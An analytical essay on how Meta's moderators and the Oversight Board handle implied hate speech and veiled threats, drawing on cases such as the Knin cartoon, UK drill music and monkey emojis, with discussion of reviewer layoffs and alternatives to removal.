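Meta tells its reviewers to look at a post's pictures, caption, overlaid text and surrounding comments. Reviewers can't always do this. In one of two cases in the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a software fault sent a Portuguese post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

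Reviewers also have little time. A reviewer who had to decide 400 posts (an invented figure) in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each. The video in the Knin case below runs for two minutes and ten seconds, so this reviewer would fall behind just by watching all of it.

Most reviewers work "at scale", deciding large numbers of ordinary cases. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, Meta instructs these reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and ignore the author's intent, so that their decisions are consistent and don't depend on personal opinion. Meta's specialists, who handle escalated cases, have more context and may consider intent.

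Judging review questions by how consistently reviewers answer them favors questions with obvious answers. Nearly all reviewers will agree on "Does this post name an ethnic group?", but they will differ more on "Would readers take these rats to be Serbs?" If each reviewer answers the second question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, two reviewers will agree on only 68% of posts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On the first question they might agree 99% of the time. A manager who measured agreement would therefore prefer the first question, even though it gives the wrong result for every allegory.

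Reviewers with more time and expertise can still miss implied meaning. During the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024, a Facebook user shared a picture of a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. The caption was "Here we go again", and text on the picture gave a time and place to gather. Only software assessed the post until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta's experts then decided that it contained no threat and no target. The Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) rejects that reading and suggests that moderators, and even Meta's policy teams, interpret their guidance "too formulaically", as a checklist of separate elements. The guidance was mainly for text, but the threat in this post came from the combination of the picture, the caption, and the time and place to gather.

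### The Knin cartoon

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. In it, rats overrun a city, decide they want a "pure rat country" and persecute the residents. A piper then leads them into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone else lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs, but it contains several clues that the rats represent them.

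| Clue | What local viewers could be expected to know |
|---|---|
| The city is called Knin instead of Hamelin | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991–95 |
| The piper comes from the village of Čavoglave | The singer of a well-known anti-Serb war song was born there |
| The rats sing about Momčilo Dujić | Dujić was a Serbian resistance leader in the Second World War |
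| The rats leave in a tractor | Some Serbs fled on tractors when Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 |

Any one of these might be a coincidence, but it is hard to think of another reason for all four.

The video had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times to leave it up, and none escalated it. Meta's software automatically rejects further reports after a certain number of such decisions, so the continuing complaints didn't lead to another review.

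Carelessness probably does not explain 40 identical mistakes. If each reviewer had independently had a 20% chance of deciding to remove the video, the chance of all 40 leaving it up would have been about 1 in 7,500 (0.8⁴⁰). The reviewers probably interpreted the rule the same way. The Oversight Board also concluded that they did, and that they thought the policy required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

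Meta was also unsure whether the video broke the letter of its hate speech policy. When the Board selected the case, Meta removed the video for breaking only the spirit of the policy, but later decided that it had broken the letter too. The Board agreed, and also found a veiled threat because the video celebrates a violent expulsion. Meta had not considered the video a threat because it wanted a "more overt connection" between the rats and the displaced Serbs.

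The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers that its policy covers implicit references to protected groups when people would reasonably understand them. Meta accepted this only in part. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta commits to removing implicit hate speech if the post has been escalated and the company "can reasonably understand the user's intent". This test depends on the author's intent rather than the reader's understanding, and it leaves the decision to specialists. It wouldn't have helped with the cartoon, because no reviewer escalated it.

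Meta defends leaving ambiguous posts up with the example of a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express admiration or horror. The policy is sensible for that caption, but the cartoon had no comparable second reading. By 2026, Meta's public rules had changed to allow it to remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context shows that a post breaks the rules, and they did not mention intent.

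### A song removed as a veiled threat

Meta's test for veiled threats, which only its specialists may apply, uses two signals. The primary signal is in the post itself, such as a reference to past violence. The secondary signal comes from outside the post, when a local expert, the police or the person targeted confirms that the post is threatening.

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerns a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", by the rapper Chinx (OS), that a small Instagram account posted in January 2022. Drill is a kind of rap in which performers describe street violence in the first person and mix fact with boasting. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review the track and warned that it could provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta removed the clip, treating a reference to a 2017 shooting as the primary signal and the police's warning as the secondary one.

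The account's owner appealed, and the appeal went by mistake to an at-scale reviewer, who found nothing wrong and restored the clip. Meta removed it again eight days later, after a second request from the police. Its staff also removed 52 other posts containing the track, and its software removed another 112. The removals put Chinx's own account over the limit for penalties, and Meta eventually deleted the account.

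The Oversight Board accepted the primary signal but not the secondary one. A song about a shooting that happened five years earlier is not evidence that somebody is in danger now. The Board would have given more weight to earlier lyrics that had led to violence, or to a complaint from the supposed target. It also pointed out that boasting about violence is normal in drill.

Meta's specialists had extra context, but they seem to have misunderstood the words. They took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts translated them as "gun" and "shot". This mistake might make the lyrics seem less threatening, so it doesn't explain why Meta removed the clip. It suggests that Meta relied heavily on the police, who had reported the song and supplied the evidence against it.

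Police requests of this kind focused on a single genre. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the Metropolitan Police asked platforms to review or remove music content 992 times, and every request concerned drill. Platforms removed content in response to 879 of them. (The Board's decision gives 286 requests and 255 removals, which the police corrected in January 2023.)

The Board had to explain why it treated the song differently from the cartoon. One reason it gave was that almost 400 people had reported the cartoon and nobody had reported the song. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cartoon drew about one report for every 960 views and the account that posted the song had fewer than 1,000 followers. If each follower had watched the song once, the same rate would have produced about one report. A better reason is that anyone who knew the region's history could see the hostility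 in the cartoon, while the danger in the song depended on information from the police.

### A clear rule that reviewers still missed

The rule was unclear in the Knin case, but Meta's current policy explicitly bans comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible sign of such a comparison. Reviewers still left up both posts that the Oversight Board considered in its 2026 emoji decision.

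The first was a Brazilian video of two film characters arguing over who owned a monkey. Added text labeled the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption was a monkey emoji. The second was a comment on an Irish video. The video condemned racist abuse of a Black woman, and the commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to having fun in the street with "all the" monkey emojis. In both cases, readers have to work out that the monkeys stand for Black people.

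Meta's classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify its language as English. Human reviewers then rejected the users' appeals. Meta attributed the reviewers' mistakes to ambiguity, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and software. A clearer rule would have addressed few of these causes.

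A ban on the emoji would not work either. The Board looked at the most popular public posts containing it and found that most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. Some people used it to condemn racism, and some who appeared to be Black used it about themselves.

At the time of the decision, Meta said it used LLMs for a second opinion, mainly on posts it had already flagged for removal. That can correct false alarms, but it can't find posts like these, which nobody had flagged.

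### Whose reading counts

Meta's reply on the Knin case relies on the author's intention. The secondary signal for veiled threats gives some weight to how the target understands a post. The Board's recommendation relies on how a reasonable reader would understand it. These standards often produce the same result, but not always, and they can require different evidence.

Courts apply similar rules to implied meaning. In the United States, a court asks whether a statement conveys a serious threat, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would regard the words as threatening violence. English courts in defamation cases consider what an ordinary reasonable reader would understand, whatever the author intended. They also recognize meanings that depend on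 special knowledge. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), an amateur golfer sued over a chocolate advertisement that used his likeness without his consent. People who knew the rules of amateur sport could infer that he had taken money for it. Courts have months to hear evidence about this kind of context, which reviewers don't have.

A Russian-language post from April 2026, described in the Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026), is a good test of the three standards. After a Ukrainian official suggested admitting more foreign workers, including Africans, the author ridiculed the public's outrage. He wrote that Ukraine would be lucky to get migrants "from the most backward countries", and that decades of bad policy had left Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's software removed the post for comparing people to insects and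 upheld the removal on appeal, without any human review. The author told the Board that he had been defending migrants.

| Standard | Evidence needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Author's intention | The author's explanation, checked against the rest of the post and his other posts | Leave up, if his explanation is sincere |
| Targeted group's understanding | Views of Ukrainians abroad and of African migrants | Uncertain, because either group could feel insulted |
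| Reasonable reader's understanding | The whole post and the official's statement | Probably leave up, as sarcasm about policy and prejudice |

The targeted group's understanding is the hardest standard to apply here, because there are two possible groups and the members of either may disagree. It helps in cases like Knin, where Serbs would recognize the tractor and a stranger might not. Judging by the author's intention protects people who express themselves clumsily, but also anyone who can invent a believable excuse. The reasonable reader standard avoids both problems only if the platform decides how much that reader knows. For the cartoon, the Board assumed a reader who knew the region's history.

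Meta now accepts that removing the Ukrainian post was a mistake, but for a different reason. It says "scattering" describes the behavior of some Ukrainians, not their inherent qualities. This reading is still literal, like the one it replaced, because it would also protect the same sentence if someone who despised Ukrainians had written it.

Reasonable readers can also disagree after long deliberation. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Taken literally, "even if" doesn't assert that any refugee has done so. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a majority of the Oversight Board understood the video to accuse refugees as a group. Meta thought it accused only some refugees, and a minority of the Board thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions.

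### Five indicators and the case for human review

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) proposes to help reviewers by telling them what to look for. ICCT lists five indicators of implicit extremist content:

1. Concealed meaning, such as euphemisms, altered images, irony or a misleading cover picture.
2. Links to extremist groups, through their symbols, slogans or slang.
3. Misuse of past or current events, such as denying an established crime or praising those who took part in it.
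4. Implicit prompts to act, such as appeals to honor, self-defense or revenge.
5. Presumed intent to cause harm, which reviewers infer from a post's likely purpose or consequences.

The indicators would have given the Knin reviewers reason to look more closely, because the cartoon conceals its subject and celebrates the expulsion of Serbs. But the drill track also contains slang and refers to past violence, and a nervous reviewer could read it as a prompt to take revenge. ICCT designed the list for extremist content, not for rap, and stresses that context matters. Still, the indicators are more useful for deciding what to examine than for deciding what to conclude. The fifth, that a post is meant to cause harm, is itself a conclusion, because a reviewer can apply it only after settling most of the case.

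ICCT argues that only trained people can apply the indicators reliably. Automated systems miss satire and cultural references that people understand, and they tend to remove a post when a milder response would do. ICCT recommends that software screen posts first and that trained reviewers judge the difficult ones, with more than one person looking at each.

This argument is stronger against older classifiers than against current LLMs, which ICCT doesn't compare with reviewers on the same posts. ICCT also supports it with an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI projects failed, but that study was about financial returns, not moderation.

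Reviewers have a mixed record on implied meaning. They left the Knin cartoon up about 40 times, missed both monkey posts, and mistook the mocking "we will kill you" posts for real threats. Even annotators with plenty of time often disagree about what a sentence implies. The Knin mistakes came from instructions that Meta didn't let reviewers ignore, so those mistakes don't show that people can't recognize an allegory. The hundreds of users who reported the cartoon evidently recognized it. But reviewers' judgement depends on how the platform trains, equips and instructs them.

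The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the job had damaged their mental health. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who spent years looking at the worst material on social media without anybody telling them what the work was for. Dupré reports that in Kenya, critics called Meta's longtime contractor Sama a "sweatshop" because of its low pay and treatment of staff. Keeping more people in these jobs under the same conditions would preserve human judgement but leave them exposed to the same harms. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, considers this a no-win situation that Meta created by building platforms too large to manage.

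### How many reviewers have gone

ICCT warned in December 2025 that platforms were dismissing human moderators, whom it considers indispensable. It reports that Twitter, now X, dismissed about 4,400 contract moderators after its takeover, which was in October 2022, not in 2020 as ICCT states.

ICCT also writes that up to 2,000 moderators lost their jobs because Meta ended a contract in Spain. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the number slightly higher, reporting that the contractor, Telus International, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025. In September 2026, a small union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it called retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

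ICCT counted about 800 dismissals at TikTok in Malaysia and the Netherlands in 2024 and expected hundreds more in Germany and Britain. TikTok cut more staff in 2026 in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, though The Straits Times could not get a figure for Singapore (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are opposing their dismissal.

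Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Dupré reversed part of this by writing that some teams still had two-thirds of their staff, but Heer quotes the original wording. Meta's 90% target for AI review refers to workload, not the number of employees.

Adding these figures together would be misleading, because some count contractors and others count employees, and not every lost job has been automated. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the companies are also moving some of the work elsewhere. Moving the work can affect how well implied meaning is reviewed as much as cutting jobs does, because a new reviewer may speak the language without knowing the local history.

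### The objection to punishing inferred meaning

A platform that removes a post for what it implies penalizes the author for a statement that someone else put into words. People can avoid banned words, but they can't foresee every inference. The Board's own test, which it takes from human rights law, requires rules clear enough for people to know in advance what they may say.

Implied meaning is harder to judge in art. In the drill decision, the Oversight Board quotes a United Nations expert's warning that interpretations of an artwork "do not necessarily coincide with the author's intended meaning". Meta concedes in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence* that exaggerated lyrics can be difficult to tell from genuine threats. Yet it told the Board that it errs on the side of removal in such cases.

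The harm is likely to fall more heavily on some speakers than others. Because suspicious readers find more hostility in the same words, a reviewer who expects young Black rappers to be violent will find threats in lines that would be taken as performance from someone else. The Metropolitan Police's requests show that an official body can add to that suspicion. Index on Censorship criticises such requests in the title of *An insidious and unlegislated form of policing?*

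Literal rules don't always protect speech, though. Software removed the Ukrainian post because of a single word, regardless of the author's argument. Literal rules also let people post abuse disguised as allegory, and the Board notes that such abuse can silence the people it targets. The objection is therefore persuasive where an innocent reading is plausible, as with the song, but much less persuasive for the cartoon. It is also stronger against deleting an account than against asking an author to reconsider.

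### Responses short of removal

In *Would it stay up?*, Karg compares the written hate speech rules of nine platforms and finds that those of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social include milder measures, such as a label or reduced reach.

The mildest measure is a warning to the author. Instagram may tell users that it has flagged their comment and offer them the chance to delete it. Users who hadn't noticed an insulting implication can then reword the comment, and users who were wrongly flagged can ignore the warning. It does little to deter those who meant the insult. The Oversight Board encourages Meta to explore such measures for ambiguous posts. Meta couldn't tell the Board whether the Irish commenter had received a warning, because it keeps such data for only 30 days.

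Reducing a post's reach limits the damage without deleting it. ICCT suggests shadow-banning, which means hiding a post from most people. The author usually isn't told, and so can't appeal. The Board rejected labels and reduced reach for both the cartoon and the monkey posts, saying they would not adequately protect people from the effects of such content, but it offered no measurements to support this.

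Labels work best when there is a specific falsehood to correct. During the 2024 riots, fact-checkers labelled posts that gave a false name for the Southport attacker, and Meta reduced their visibility within hours. A picture that only suggests Muslims are dangerous makes no specific false claim for a label to correct. Posts may also go unlabelled. The Oversight Board cites research on five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the riots. Only one of their 1,060 posts had a Community Note, a correction written by other users.

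A second review can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the platform combines the two opinions. Suppose each reviewer independently recognizes 60% of harmful posts and mistakes 10% of harmless ones for harmful.

| Rule | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Remove if both reviewers agree | 36% | 1% |
| Remove if either reviewer objects | 84% | 19% |

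A platform could instead remove a post when both reviewers object and escalate it to specialists when they disagree. In a queue of 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, specialists would receive 48 harmful posts and 162 harmless ones. This would add a lot of work, but specialists would see cases that at-scale reviewers seldom escalate on their own.

These figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. The reviewers of the Knin cartoon interpreted the rule the same way, so a forty-first opinion under the same instructions would probably have added nothing. A second reviewer is more useful when given different information or a different question, such as what the tractor would mean to people in Knin.
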